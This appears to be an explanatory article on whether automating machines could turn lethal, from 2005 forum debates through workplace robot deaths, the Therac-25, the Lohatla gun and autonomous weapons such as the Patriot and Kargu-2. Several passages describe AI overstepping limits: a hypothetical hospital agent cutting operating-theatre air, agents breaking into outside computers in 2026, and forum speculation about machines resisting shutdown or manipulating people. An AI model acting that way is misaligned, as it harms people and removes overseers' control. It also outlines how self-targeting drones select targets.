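# Whether machines that automate tasks will become a lethal threat to humans, and how soon

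## How the question was asked around 2005

Automation means having a machine do a task that a person used to do. It is much older than the computer. Water mills took over grinding grain, and power looms took over weaving. For most of that history, people worried about lost wages and injuries such as crushed hands. The idea that machines doing human work might one day kill people in large numbers, or take control away from them, appeared mainly in fiction.

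In the mid-2000s the question also appeared in newspapers and on internet forums. The US Army was preparing to send armed robots to Iraq, and shops were selling robot vacuum cleaners. People asked, some of them seriously, whether such machines would ever become deadly to humans, and how soon. Many who answered thought the danger was not close because the machines were too clumsy and their software was too bad.

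### Automation, autonomy and some other terms

Autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses its own actions without a person directing or approving each one. People often confuse it with automation. A dishwasher automates nearly all of the washing-up but has almost no autonomy, because it runs a fixed cycle. A driverless taxi has a good deal of autonomy if it picks its own lane and speed.

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically under the control of a program. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, detects a wall or the top of a staircase and turns away.

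In machine learning, a programmer supplies many examples and a procedure that adjusts a program until its outputs fit them, instead of writing out the rules. Many spam filters in 2005 were made this way, using messages that people had marked as junk. A language model is a program that predicts which words come next in a text, and is now made by machine learning. The large language models behind ChatGPT can answer questions and write code. In 2005 language models were small, and typically helped speech recognition software choose between phrases that sound alike.

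Some definitions of an AI agent are broader than others. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a standards definition that covers any automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals, which arguably includes a robot vacuum cleaner. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines an agent more narrowly, as a system that makes plans, works through tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. The word now usually means a program, built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. To fix a software bug, for example, such an agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

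### The machines of 2005

The serious robots were in factories. In *Worldwide investment in industrial robots up 17% in 2004* (2005), the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe estimated that between 848,000 and 1,120,000 industrial robots were in use at the end of 2004, depending on whether a robot lasts twelve years or fifteen. Japan had 329 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, and the United States had 69. The German and French car industries had more than one robot for every ten production workers.

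These machines show how far automation can go with hardly any autonomy. A welding arm follows the same programmed path for each car. The American company iRobot described the weakness of this approach in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2005), filed before it sold shares to the public. It wrote that early robots repeat actions in specific, known environments and cope poorly with unknown or changing ones. iRobot had a commercial reason to say so, because it was selling an alternative to such robots.

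That alternative was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner, of which iRobot had sold more than 1.2 million in three years. Its design goes back to work that Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company, did at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1980s. The accepted view then was that an intelligent robot needed a complete internal model of the world and had to reason about how each action would change that model. Brooks noticed that insects get by with very little computation, and he built robots from layers of simple behaviours that all run at the same time. In a cleaning robot, the bottom layer avoids collisions and has the highest priority. "Clean floor" is near the top, and takes effect only when no lower layer has to deal with a problem such as a chair leg in the way or a flat battery. No one has to tell the robot where the furniture is. A Roomba therefore has more autonomy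 than a welding arm, although it decides little more than which way to turn.

Military ground robots mostly looked for bombs. iRobot had sold the US military more than 200 PackBots, small tracked machines for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and most had gone to Afghanistan and Iraq. According to The Vindicator's *Robots take on warrior roles*, the Army's stock of combat robots grew from 150 to 2,400 between 2004 and the end of the following year.

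People argued about an armed version of another bomb-disposal robot, the Talon. This version, called SWORDS, carried a machine gun, and the Army displayed one at a car show in Washington (Gilmore, 2006, *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'*). A year earlier, an Associated Press report in The Washington Times (2005) had announced that the Army would send 18 of them to Iraq in March or April 2005, and that they would be the first armed robotic vehicles to see combat. Each cost $200,000, moved at about four miles an hour and ran for one to four hours on its batteries. The operator sat up to half a mile away and used two joysticks and a video screen. SWORDS fired only when the operator identified a target on the video and pressed a button, and officials were quick to tell the reporter that it was not the killer robot of science fiction.

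By the definition above, SWORDS was barely a robot. The military news site StrategyPage complained in *The Cylons Among Us* (2007) that SWORDS and some 8,000 other ground "robots" and unmanned aircraft in the war zone were remote-control devices, like the radio-controlled cars and planes in toy shops. SWORDS carried a machine gun but had almost no autonomy, and so had less than the Roomba, which cleaned carpets.

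### The army of the future

A plan to put autonomy and weapons into the same machine changed the tone. On 16 February 2005 The New York Times published Tim Weiner's report on the Pentagon's robot soldiers, "New Model Army Soldier Rolls Closer to Battle". MIT CSAIL's *new model army soldier rolls closer battle*, a notice on the computer science laboratory's website, pointed readers to the article with a line about "a new generation of soldiers, far different from the army it has".

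A day later the article appeared on the discussion site MetaFilter under the heading *Please drop your weapon. You have ten seconds to comply* (2005), which echoes the film *RoboCop*. The post opens by quoting Weiner's report that, according to the lawyers, "there are no prohibitions against robots making life-or-death decisions". The Pentagon was spending $127 billion on its Future Combat Systems programme. Armed robots that make decisions were a significant part of the programme, though they might not arrive until 2035. The post also highlighted that such a robot might have to choose whether to destroy a tank or a school bus.

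Estimates of the programme's cost varied with how much of it they covered. iRobot, which was developing a reconnaissance robot for the programme, cited a Government Accountability Office finding that the first stage alone, covering about a third of the Army's active combat brigades, could cost more than $108 billion.

Cost was also an argument for robot soldiers. Government Executive's *No Robots in TRICARE* (2005), a short item in a magazine for federal officials, gave the moral questions one sentence and then cited the figures in Weiner's report. The Pentagon owed its soldiers $653 billion in future retirement benefits that it could not then pay. A soldier cost about $4 million over a lifetime, and a robot might cost a tenth of that or less.

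The other argument for sending robots was that one could be lost without a soldier dying. Strange Horizons, a science fiction magazine, quoted Colonel Bruce Jette, one of the officers in charge of introducing the machines, as saying he would have no problem writing to iRobot: "I'm sorry your robot died, can we get another?" In the same article, Brooks compared sending robots with giving soldiers body armour.

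Neither argument requires the robot to decide anything, since a remote-controlled machine spares a soldier's life just as well. Foster-Miller, the maker of SWORDS, seems to have agreed. *Military Robots Get Machine Guns* (javaxman, 2004) reported the news of the armed Talon on Slashdot, a forum popular with programmers, where one reader quoted a company spokesman: "The labs like autonomy, but the users themselves always like to have control." Another reader objected to talk of robots harming humans, writing that humans were harming other humans by remote control.

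### Jokes, mostly

Much of the public discussion was comedy, some of it by people who knew the subject. Daniel H. Wilson completed a doctorate in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University in 2005 and that November published a humorous paperback, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*. Gerson (2005), writing for the university, listed chapters on surviving a car chase with an unmanned vehicle, spotting a robot that mimics a human and fooling speech recognition. "All the information is real, but it's meant to be fun," Wilson told him. Microsoft Research, announcing a talk by Wilson of the same title, called the book a "witty yet legitimate introduction to contemporary robotics". A less charmed reader of an advance copy described a couple of pages on how sensors or AI work, followed by ways to defeat them, with bad jokes throughout.

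That reader was writing on Slashdot, where *Defend Yourself in the Imminent Robot Rebellion* (A Dafa Disciple, 2005) had announced the book on 31 October. It drew nearly 300 comments, many of them jokes. People recommended robot insurance and logical paradoxes, and one man said the uprising had begun because his toaster had burned the toast twice. In January 2006, *How to Survive a Robot Uprising*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2006), shared some survival tips in the same spirit and asked readers for better ones. Schneier described the post as something silly for a Friday but published it on a Tuesday, and many of the hundred or so replies were about the wrong day.

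Both threads are mostly technically minded people amusing each other, not surveys of what the public believed. The same person might have answered quite differently if asked seriously. But a few did answer seriously, and many of the jokes only work if the reader accepts some claim about what machines can't do.

### The supposed limits

These are the claims that someone could check against later machines, with the objections that people raised at the time.

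1. Machines are easily confused. "For every robotic sensor there's a weakness," Wilson told Gerson. The tips on Schneier's blog included hiding in street traffic or near a waterfall, and putting rocks in one's shoes to spoil recognition by gait. One commenter had evidence from real disaster sites, where rescue robots had serious trouble with supermarket plastic bags, which wrapped around the sensors and got into the motors. In the 2004 Slashdot thread a reader doubted that a ground robot could soon tell a guerrilla with a rocket launcher from a farmer carrying a length of irrigation pipe. Against all this, driverless vehicles had finished a race across the desert only weeks before Wilson's book reached Slashdot.

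2. Software is bad, and it crashes. Schneier's readers proposed sending the robots a batch of badly tested updates, or wearing a T-shirt with a few lines of faulty code on it to hang any machine that read them. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had already made the case against software at length and without the T-shirt. Poor software is a doubtful comfort, though, if an outsider can use the flaw to take the machine over. A commenter on the armed Talon expected that after the government had spent billions, some kid would find "an 80 cent way to turn it against us".

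3. Batteries run out. If an iPod could not drive two earphones for more than five hours, one of Schneier's readers argued, a tracked robot with lasers would not be a long-term problem. SWORDS, with its one to four hours, bears him out for 2005. Another reader replied that people need fuel too, and that their supply lines also break. The first answered that a backpack of bagels would keep him going for a very long time, but conceded that robots running on fuel cells or petrol would be more dangerous.

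4. People can switch them off. A Slashdot reader who worked with industrial robots pointed to the big red emergency buttons: "We control the button." Another recalled that "you can always unplug them" had been the stock answer since the 1950s and thought it was wearing thin, since computers now asked for confirmation before shutting down, went on drawing power when apparently off, and increasingly had backup batteries. On Schneier's blog a former computer science student dropped the jokes altogether. Machines that learn from their mistakes would be everywhere, he wrote, and while no single one need be very cunning, a network of them would have the home advantage, and people might lose "for a long time".

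5. Machines have no reason to attack. Nothing will rebel unless somebody puts AI in it, one Slashdot reader said, so the average toaster is safe. A reader of Schneier's put it in terms of evolution: humans go to war for complex evolutionary reasons, and if machines had to depend on people in order to reproduce, the violent ones would die out. The objection came from someone thinking about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Build a self-aware machine, tell it to obey or be erased, and the rule itself gives the machine a motive to resist.

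6. Machines would not need force. Unlike the rest, this is a reason to worry even if robots stay clumsy and short of battery. An AI that got control of the financial systems could leave everything else alone, a Slashdot reader suggested, because people would "carry on doing what they're told as usual". Another had a hunch that the first AI would get rid of humans by social engineering, that is, by manipulating people rather than hardware. A third said it had already happened: the machines that took over were corporations, more than a century ago, and they have no off switch. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, had raised a more sober form of the worry in 2000, that people might drift into depending on machines until they could no longer turn them off.

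## What makes a machine a lethal threat

People who argued about deadly machines in 2005 often meant different things by "deadly". Pointing out that batteries run out is a good answer to someone who fears a tracked robot with a machine gun, but not to someone who fears a program in control of the banks. "Deadly" covers at least four kinds of danger, and the answer to "will it ever happen?" is different for each.

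A machine kills by accident when nobody built it to harm people and it is not pursuing harm. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing or approving each one. An unauthorised action is one that a machine takes in pursuit of its task without its operators' permission, and such an action could kill. Machines are a threat to humanity if they could kill most people or permanently take control away from them.

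| | Ability | Autonomy | Aim | Scale | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental killing | Enough force, heat or radiation to kill | None needed | No harmful aim | Usually one person at a time | Yes, since at least 1979 |
| Killing by an autonomous weapon | Finding a target and hitting it | Choice of target | Comes from the people who activate it | Depends on the weapon and how many there are | Weapons that can do it exist, but individual deaths are hard to prove |
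| Killing through unauthorised action | Reaching something that lives depend on | Choice of means | A task, which may be harmless in itself | Depends on what the machine reaches | No confirmed death |
| Threat to humanity | Harming or controlling people across most of the world, despite attempts to stop it | High, unless people direct the machines | The machines' own, or that of the people using them | Most people alive | No |

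Unauthorised action is probably the least familiar of these. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to cut the electricity bill. The agent finds a way into the ventilation controls, which nobody meant it to touch, and turns off the air in an operating theatre. The agent chose this method itself, which a welding arm never does, although hurting a patient was not part of its goal. AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers in 2026, so machines now choose forbidden methods, although nobody is known to have died as a result.

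To threaten humanity, rather than cause many separate accidents, machines would have to do harm in many countries, keep doing it after people noticed, and get power and repairs with or without human help. People can calculate a rate for factory deaths because they recur, but they can only argue about and forecast whether a catastrophe that has never happened will occur.

Some deliberate killings with a robot fall outside all four. On 7 July 2016, police in Dallas used a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a man suspected of shooting more than a dozen people. James Madison University's *Explosives Used on US Police Robot to Kill* (2016) describes the worldwide scrutiny that followed. Officers chose the target, time and method, and the robot carried the explosive. Like the Army's SWORDS, it had almost no autonomy.

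### Two factory workers

In January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford casting plant in Michigan, became the first person known to have been killed by a robot. Litton Systems had built a five-storey storage system at the plant, in which one-ton wheeled vehicles with mechanical arms fetched castings from the shelves. Williams climbed to the third level, where a vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him, and no one found him for half an hour.

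Accounts differ on the date and on why he was there. The Michigan Court of Appeals, in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987), gave the date as 26 January and said he had gone in to investigate a malfunction. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* says he was fetching a part from a storage bin in a system whose robot was too slow. His family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

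A jury found Litton negligent and awarded the family $10 million. Litton settled for less, without admitting fault, and then tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford had agreed to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lockout was on to keep machinery from moving while someone was inside. The lead opinion in the Michigan Supreme Court, *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (Levin, 1989), rejected the claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses. The courts ruled on who should pay but did not decide whether Ford had let Williams in with the lockout off.

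The vehicle moved as part of the storage system's work, with a man in its path, and nothing in the legal record suggests that it chose to hit him. People made the choices that mattered when they decided how to build the system and how to let others into it.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan, while checking a faulty robot. Opening the safety barrier would have cut the power, but he jumped over it and then apparently switched the robot on by mistake. The robot pinned him against another machine, and his colleagues could not stop it because they did not know how to operate it. The local labour standards bureau investigated and concluded that workers were not familiar enough with the machines and that regulation was too weak. The plant removed the robot and put man-high fences around the two others.

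A few years later the International Labour Organization cited this death in a warning about robots. It said that most mishaps came from human error and that workers could avoid them if they knew the risks better, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*. It also asked designers to build in safeguards against people straying into a robot's working area.

Human error alone is a weak explanation for deaths like one in the United States in 1984, in which a robot's design let it keep pushing after it hit a person. A die-cast operator had just attended the manufacturer's course, which taught trainees not to do what he then did. His robot pinned him against a safety pole. According to the CDC's *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, the robot stalled against his body but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague at the next station heard an air hose hissing for 10 to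 15 minutes before going to look.

### The Therac-25

A moving mass caused the factory deaths, but a software fault caused those from the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave massive overdoses, killing some patients and seriously injuring others.

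The Therac-25 had two modes. For electron treatment, it sent a fairly weak beam straight at the patient, and magnets spread the beam out. For X-ray treatment, it fired a much stronger beam at a metal target, which produced the X-rays. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, it could give the patient an overdose. In the lecture slides *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Feitelson traces the overdoses to race conditions in how the program read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of several tasks finishes first. If an operator typed in one treatment and quickly corrected it to another, part of the program could act on the old entry while the rest used the new one.

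An earlier machine had a fuse that blew when the same error occurred, which prevented harm. The Therac-25 relied on software instead. The engineering magazine Create Digital quotes Leveson as saying, "There were no independent checks that the machine was operating correctly." She added that people often blame operators for accidents caused by a machine's design, and that operators cannot catch errors they have no way to detect.

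The lack of checks also delayed diagnosis of the malfunction. After a woman was treated at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in December 1985, her skin reddened in parallel stripes, but the hospital kept treating her with the machine. According to Leveson and Turner, nobody acknowledged the malfunction until people understood the later accidents.

Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the accidents, so information about how the manufacturer developed and tested the software is incomplete. She and Turner worked from publicly available documents. According to an abstract of their paper, they attributed the overdoses mainly to software errors and the manufacturer's poor software engineering, with operator error contributing to some.

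The Therac-25 deaths were accidental, since nobody chose an overdose and the program had no goal of its own. But the case weakens one reassurance from 2005, that bad software would keep people safe from machines, because here the bad software was the danger. A programming error, unlike a worn gear, is present in every machine that runs the same program. Feitelson counts 11 Therac-25s in the United States and Canada. A similar error in a million cars could endanger far more people.

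### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during an exercise at the Lohatla training centre. News reports presented it as a story about robots, and Time described "robotic cannons" that could acquire targets and reload themselves.

The defence minister gave a more mundane account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). Eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, to fire at targets on the ground. The gun on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, it swung all the way to the left and fired along the line of guns.

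The crews had set the guns to manual, the less automated mode, when the killing happened. In manual mode, the crew aims the gun and then clamps the barrel in position. In electric mode, the barrel moves, but only within safety limits stored in a computer.

A board of inquiry found a broken connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that a pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

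The board and the police cleared the software and found no human negligence. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) quotes Richard Young, a defence computing specialist who disagreed. He said the available information suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which prevent the gun from turning outside a set arc. If he was right, someone could have prevented the deaths by fitting them, even with the broken part.

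Outsiders could not easily settle the point. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the army had finished its report, but an opposition party was still asking her to publish it, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. The number of shots is also uncertain. Lekota told parliament that one barrel had fired 15 to 20 shots in under a second, whereas Engelbrecht gives a figure of eight shells in two seconds.

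The Lohatla case does not fit neatly into any of the four senses. A gun is built to kill, so this was not accidental killing as defined above. The gun also did not act as an autonomous weapon because, according to the board's findings, it did not select anyone. The crew chose to fire at a target on the ground, and a broken part changed where the shells went. Lohatla should be grouped with the factory accidents when the aim is to prevent similar deaths.

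### How often robots kill

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) provides the best count of American cases. Layne works at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research body. He used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which gathers death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other records of deaths at work. The census has no separate code for robots, so he searched the descriptions of each death for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read the matches to check that a robot had been involved.

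He found 41 deaths in 26 years. Fixed robots accounted for 34 and mobile ones for seven. Die casting and injection moulding machines were the most common type, with six deaths, followed by forklifts and welding robots with four each. In 32 cases the description mentioned a robot moving under its own power and making direct contact with the victim. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Williams and Urada died in much the same way, close to a malfunctioning machine that still had power.

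The count is probably too low. Some descriptions are short, and Layne names words he could have added to the search, such as "manipulator". In 2017, NIOSH itself reported 61 deaths from 1992 to 2015, about 50% more than Layne's count over a shorter period. Layne does not explain the difference. He may have used stricter criteria, since he excluded cases in which the victim's job involved a robot but the robot played no part in the death.

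A newer paper, *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, analyzes severe injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator and recommends measures to limit finger amputations and guards that can detect a single hand or finger.

Layne counts 41 deaths but does not give the number of robots or workers needed to calculate a rate. A rough estimate is possible for the middle of his period, 2003 to 2007, when he counts nine deaths, or 1.8 a year. The UN's figure for 2004 was 69 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in the United States. With about 14.3 million such workers, that makes about 99,000 robots. The rate was therefore about 1.8 deaths a year for every 100,000 robots. The deaths and the robots do not match perfectly, because some deaths happened outside manufacturing and some involved vehicles that the UN would not have counted. Estimating the risk to an individual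 worker would require knowing how many people work near robots and for how long.

These numbers are also too small to show a trend. Layne counted 7, 9, 9, 7 and 9 deaths in successive periods, the first lasting six years and the others five. Chance alone would easily produce differences of that size even if the risk never changed. NIOSH said in 2017 that it suspected deaths would rise as robots became more common, and these figures neither support nor refute that. Maintenance featured in 42% of the deaths in the first half of Layne's period and 73% in the second, but the later descriptions were also fuller, so maintenance may not have become more dangerous.

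Simpler machines kill far more people than robots do. Marsh and Fosbroke, in *Trends of Occupational Fatalities Involving Machines, United States, 1992–2010*, found that the death rate from machines of all kinds fell by 2.8% a year, but about 770 American workers a year were still dying, according to a summary by LexisNexis (2015). By Layne's count, robots killed between one and two a year. These figures show that a machine needs hardly any autonomy to kill. They do not prove that a robot is safer, because most of the gap must come from how many ordinary machines there are and how many people work beside them.

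### Driverless cars

Factories can fence robots off from people, but driverless cars have to share the road with them. Layne's census would also miss most of the people at risk, because it covers only deaths at work. Waymo, an American driverless taxi company, reported that over 127 million miles, up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. This is the company's own comparison, and it covers only Waymo's cars on the roads it has chosen to serve. Other makers' cars may be better or worse. An Uber test car with a human supervisor on board killed a pedestrian in 2018.

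Deaths alone are harder to compare because they are rare. About 40,900 people died on American roads in 2023, and Americans drove about 3.25 trillion miles, which is 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, 127 million miles of driving would lead to about 1.6 deaths.

If deaths happen at random, a driverless fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would have about a 20% chance (e^−1.6) of covering that distance without a death. It would take about 240 million miles to bring that chance down to 5%. City taxis would need even more miles, because the national figure includes fast rural roads where crashes are more often fatal. A fair comparison would use a lower human rate, which takes more miles to test.

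The choice of which deaths to count also matters. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counts of fatal crashes involving driverless cars include this one, although the Waymo was standing still. For now, serious injuries are a better guide to safety than deaths because there are more of them. The injury data strongly favour Waymo's cars, but there is still little evidence on deaths.

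### Killing without a body

Every machine so far has acted physically on its victim, with an arm, a beam, a barrel or a bumper. Some Slashdot readers in 2005 thought an AI would not need to, and would work through money or by manipulating people. A crime in London shows how software can contribute to a death without moving anything.

On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for large hospitals in south-east London. They used ransomware, software that scrambles a victim's files so that the criminals can demand money to restore them. The attack greatly slowed Synnovis's testing. Hospitals could not match donated blood to patients as quickly as usual, so the health service appealed for donors of type O blood, which is safe for most people. The two worst-affected hospital trusts postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures.

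In June 2025 King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. Its investigation had found several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

People picked the target and wanted money, and the ransomware did what they intended, so this was not an unauthorised action as defined above. An AI agent could do the same damage by locking the same files in pursuit of some permitted task, without anyone having decided on the attack. It would need access to the laboratory's computers and enough skill to break into them, but no robotic arms, wheels or weapons.

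The hospital's wording is rightly cautious. Unlike a one-ton vehicle, a late test result can kill only indirectly, by depriving a doctor of information, and the patient may have died anyway. This makes such deaths hard to count. A search like Layne's, for the word "robot" in a description of the death, would miss them.

People also have a chance to interrupt the harm that software causes indirectly. Laboratory staff can run some tests by hand, and doctors can send samples elsewhere or transfuse blood that suits almost anyone. The amount of harm therefore depends partly on how well people can manage without the software.

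## Weapons that choose their own targets

People build autonomous weapons to kill and let them partly choose their victims, whereas the machines that killed factory workers hit whoever was in their way.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives much the same definition as above in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and several governments share it. Under this definition, no person chooses or approves each target once the weapon is active. Its sensors measure something such as heat, shape, weight or movement, and it attacks when the readings match a general description, called a target profile. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

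The pilot of a remote-controlled drone watches the video, picks out a truck and steers the drone into it. Many drones in Ukraine steer themselves for the last stretch, after the pilot has marked the truck, so that they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. The ICRC does not count these as autonomous weapons, because a person chose the target. Similarly, a heat-seeking missile steers itself toward an aircraft that a pilot chose.

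The Israeli Harpy is an autonomous weapon that looks much like a missile. It circles over an area and dives at any radar of the right kind that switches on, without a person choosing which one. Armies were already buying it in the 1990s.

Sometimes only a setting determines whether a drone attacks just the truck its pilot marked or any truck it finds. The camera and computer are the same in both cases, so investigators who recover the wreckage may not be able to tell which setting was in use.

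### Landmines

An anti-personnel mine also meets the definition. After a soldier buries and arms it, a pressure plate does the sensing. Its target profile is anything that presses down with more than a few kilograms of force. The mine may explode decades later, whether a soldier, a child or a cow steps on it. The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons, and its definition does not require AI.

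Most mines contain no computer, yet they kill far more people than robots do. *Landmine Monitor 2024*, an annual count by campaigners for a ban on mines, recorded at least 1,983 people killed in 2023 by mines and other leftover explosives, such as unexploded shells. Most of the casualties were civilians. Layne found 41 deaths involving robots in American workplaces over 26 years. His count covers one country and the campaigners' covers the world, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

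A weapon needs almost no intelligence to kill without human approval. Intelligence lets it search for a target instead of waiting for one, and may help it avoid hitting anything else.

### Inside a self-targeting drone

A drone that finds its own targets typically works like this:

1. Before launch, a person sets the area to search and the kinds of object to attack. They may also load pictures of the ground along the route.
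2. The drone flies to the area. Jamming often blocks satellite navigation in Ukraine, so a program can compare the camera's view with the stored pictures to stay on course.
3. Over the area, the camera sends a stream of images to an object detector. This is a program made by machine learning, from many example pictures in which people have drawn boxes around trucks, tanks or persons and labelled them.
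4. For each new image, the detector produces boxes of its own, each with a category and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". If the category is on the list and the score is above a set threshold, the program treats the object as a target.
5. The drone steers to keep the box in the middle of the picture, and explodes when it arrives.

Errors can occur at most of these steps. If the designers raise the threshold, the drone misses more real targets, and if they lower it, the drone attacks more of the wrong things. The number of wrong targets also depends on what else is in the area. Suppose a detector recognises 90% of military trucks but mistakes 5% of civilian trucks for military ones. Among 10 military trucks and 200 civilian trucks, it will pick out 9 military ones and 10 civilian ones. On a stretch of front line with no civilian traffic, the same detector would not make this mistake.

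The training pictures may also differ from real conditions. They might show clean trucks in summer, while the real ones are muddy or half under snow. According to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert in Kharkiv, said developers had trained one Russian system in virtual reality. A simulated town probably leaves out a lot of what surrounds a real petrol station.

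Even if the detector labelled everything correctly, some errors would remain because not every person is a lawful target. The laws of war protect soldiers who are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight. A camera may register a soldier dropping his rifle, but *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, a legal analysis from West Point's Lieber Institute, warns that image processing may not detect that someone is unconscious or has internal injuries, and that some people cannot drop their weapons.

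The scene can also change after launch. If a school bus stops beside the truck, a pilot can turn a remote-controlled drone away, but nobody can call back a drone that has no radio link.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them by features such as speed and path, and its launchers fire missiles at them. The crew can approve each shot or switch to an automatic mode.

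Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March one destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. On 2 April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Both governments acknowledged and investigated the deaths, so their cause is not in doubt.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The aircraft was descending towards the battery, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

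In *Army of None* (2018), the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre describes the American case. The system misidentified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. An officer ordered the launchers to be ready, and the battery fired because it was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. Relying on the software makes sense under a barrage of missiles, when people react too slowly. But in about 30 days of operations, Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while allied aircraft made about 41,000 flights. If every flight had passed a Patriot, a computer that misclassified one in 10,000 would have mistaken about four friendly aircraft for enemies.

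By the strict definition, the crew that fired at the Tornado chose to do so, but they had only a minute to decide, and their training encouraged them to believe the computer's label.

### Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area until a target appears and then explodes on it. Newspapers have often called it the first drone to kill people on its own.

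That claim comes from the UN panel of experts that monitored the arms embargo on Libya (2021). The panel described a 2020 offensive by the Tripoli government's forces against those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. It wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

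In that passage the panel did not identify any specific strike by a Kargu-2 or anyone killed by one. The word "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 or a piloted aircraft hit any particular convoy. The panel did list the delivery of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish breach of the embargo, dated 27 May 2020. The drone's presence in Libya is therefore better supported than any claim about what it did there.

Specialists quickly questioned the UN panel's account. Jack McDonald, who teaches war studies at King's College London, pointed out that the panel had not made clear whether the Kargu-2 was flying itself or under manual control, according to the AI Incident Database. Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether it had caused any casualties. She wrote on Twitter that the UN's label was new, not the event, according to Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down'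 and killed soldiers in Libya*. STM's chief executive later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button, though he had an obvious reason to say so.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026 New Scientist published a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, that ten drones without operators had killed Russian soldiers about two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's short notice of the article, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), repeats the article's headline, which is more certain than the evidence warrants.

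Kokhanovskyy said he had supplied the technology. The quadcopters flew three to five kilometres towards the front in about ten minutes, then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which an AI model searched for and attacked targets. Nobody could watch or intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones flown in afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

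No one filmed the attacks. Kokhanovskyy did not oversee the test himself and said a military unit had carried it out during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Kanal reported in *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* that he had published no video or other proof.

The bodies and the truck show that something killed soldiers there, but Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar were among the most heavily shelled places in the war. Without pictures from just before the test, nobody can rule out artillery or a piloted drone as the cause. The date is also a little odd because Russian forces were advancing at Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, so either the counter-offensive was small or the test took place earlier.

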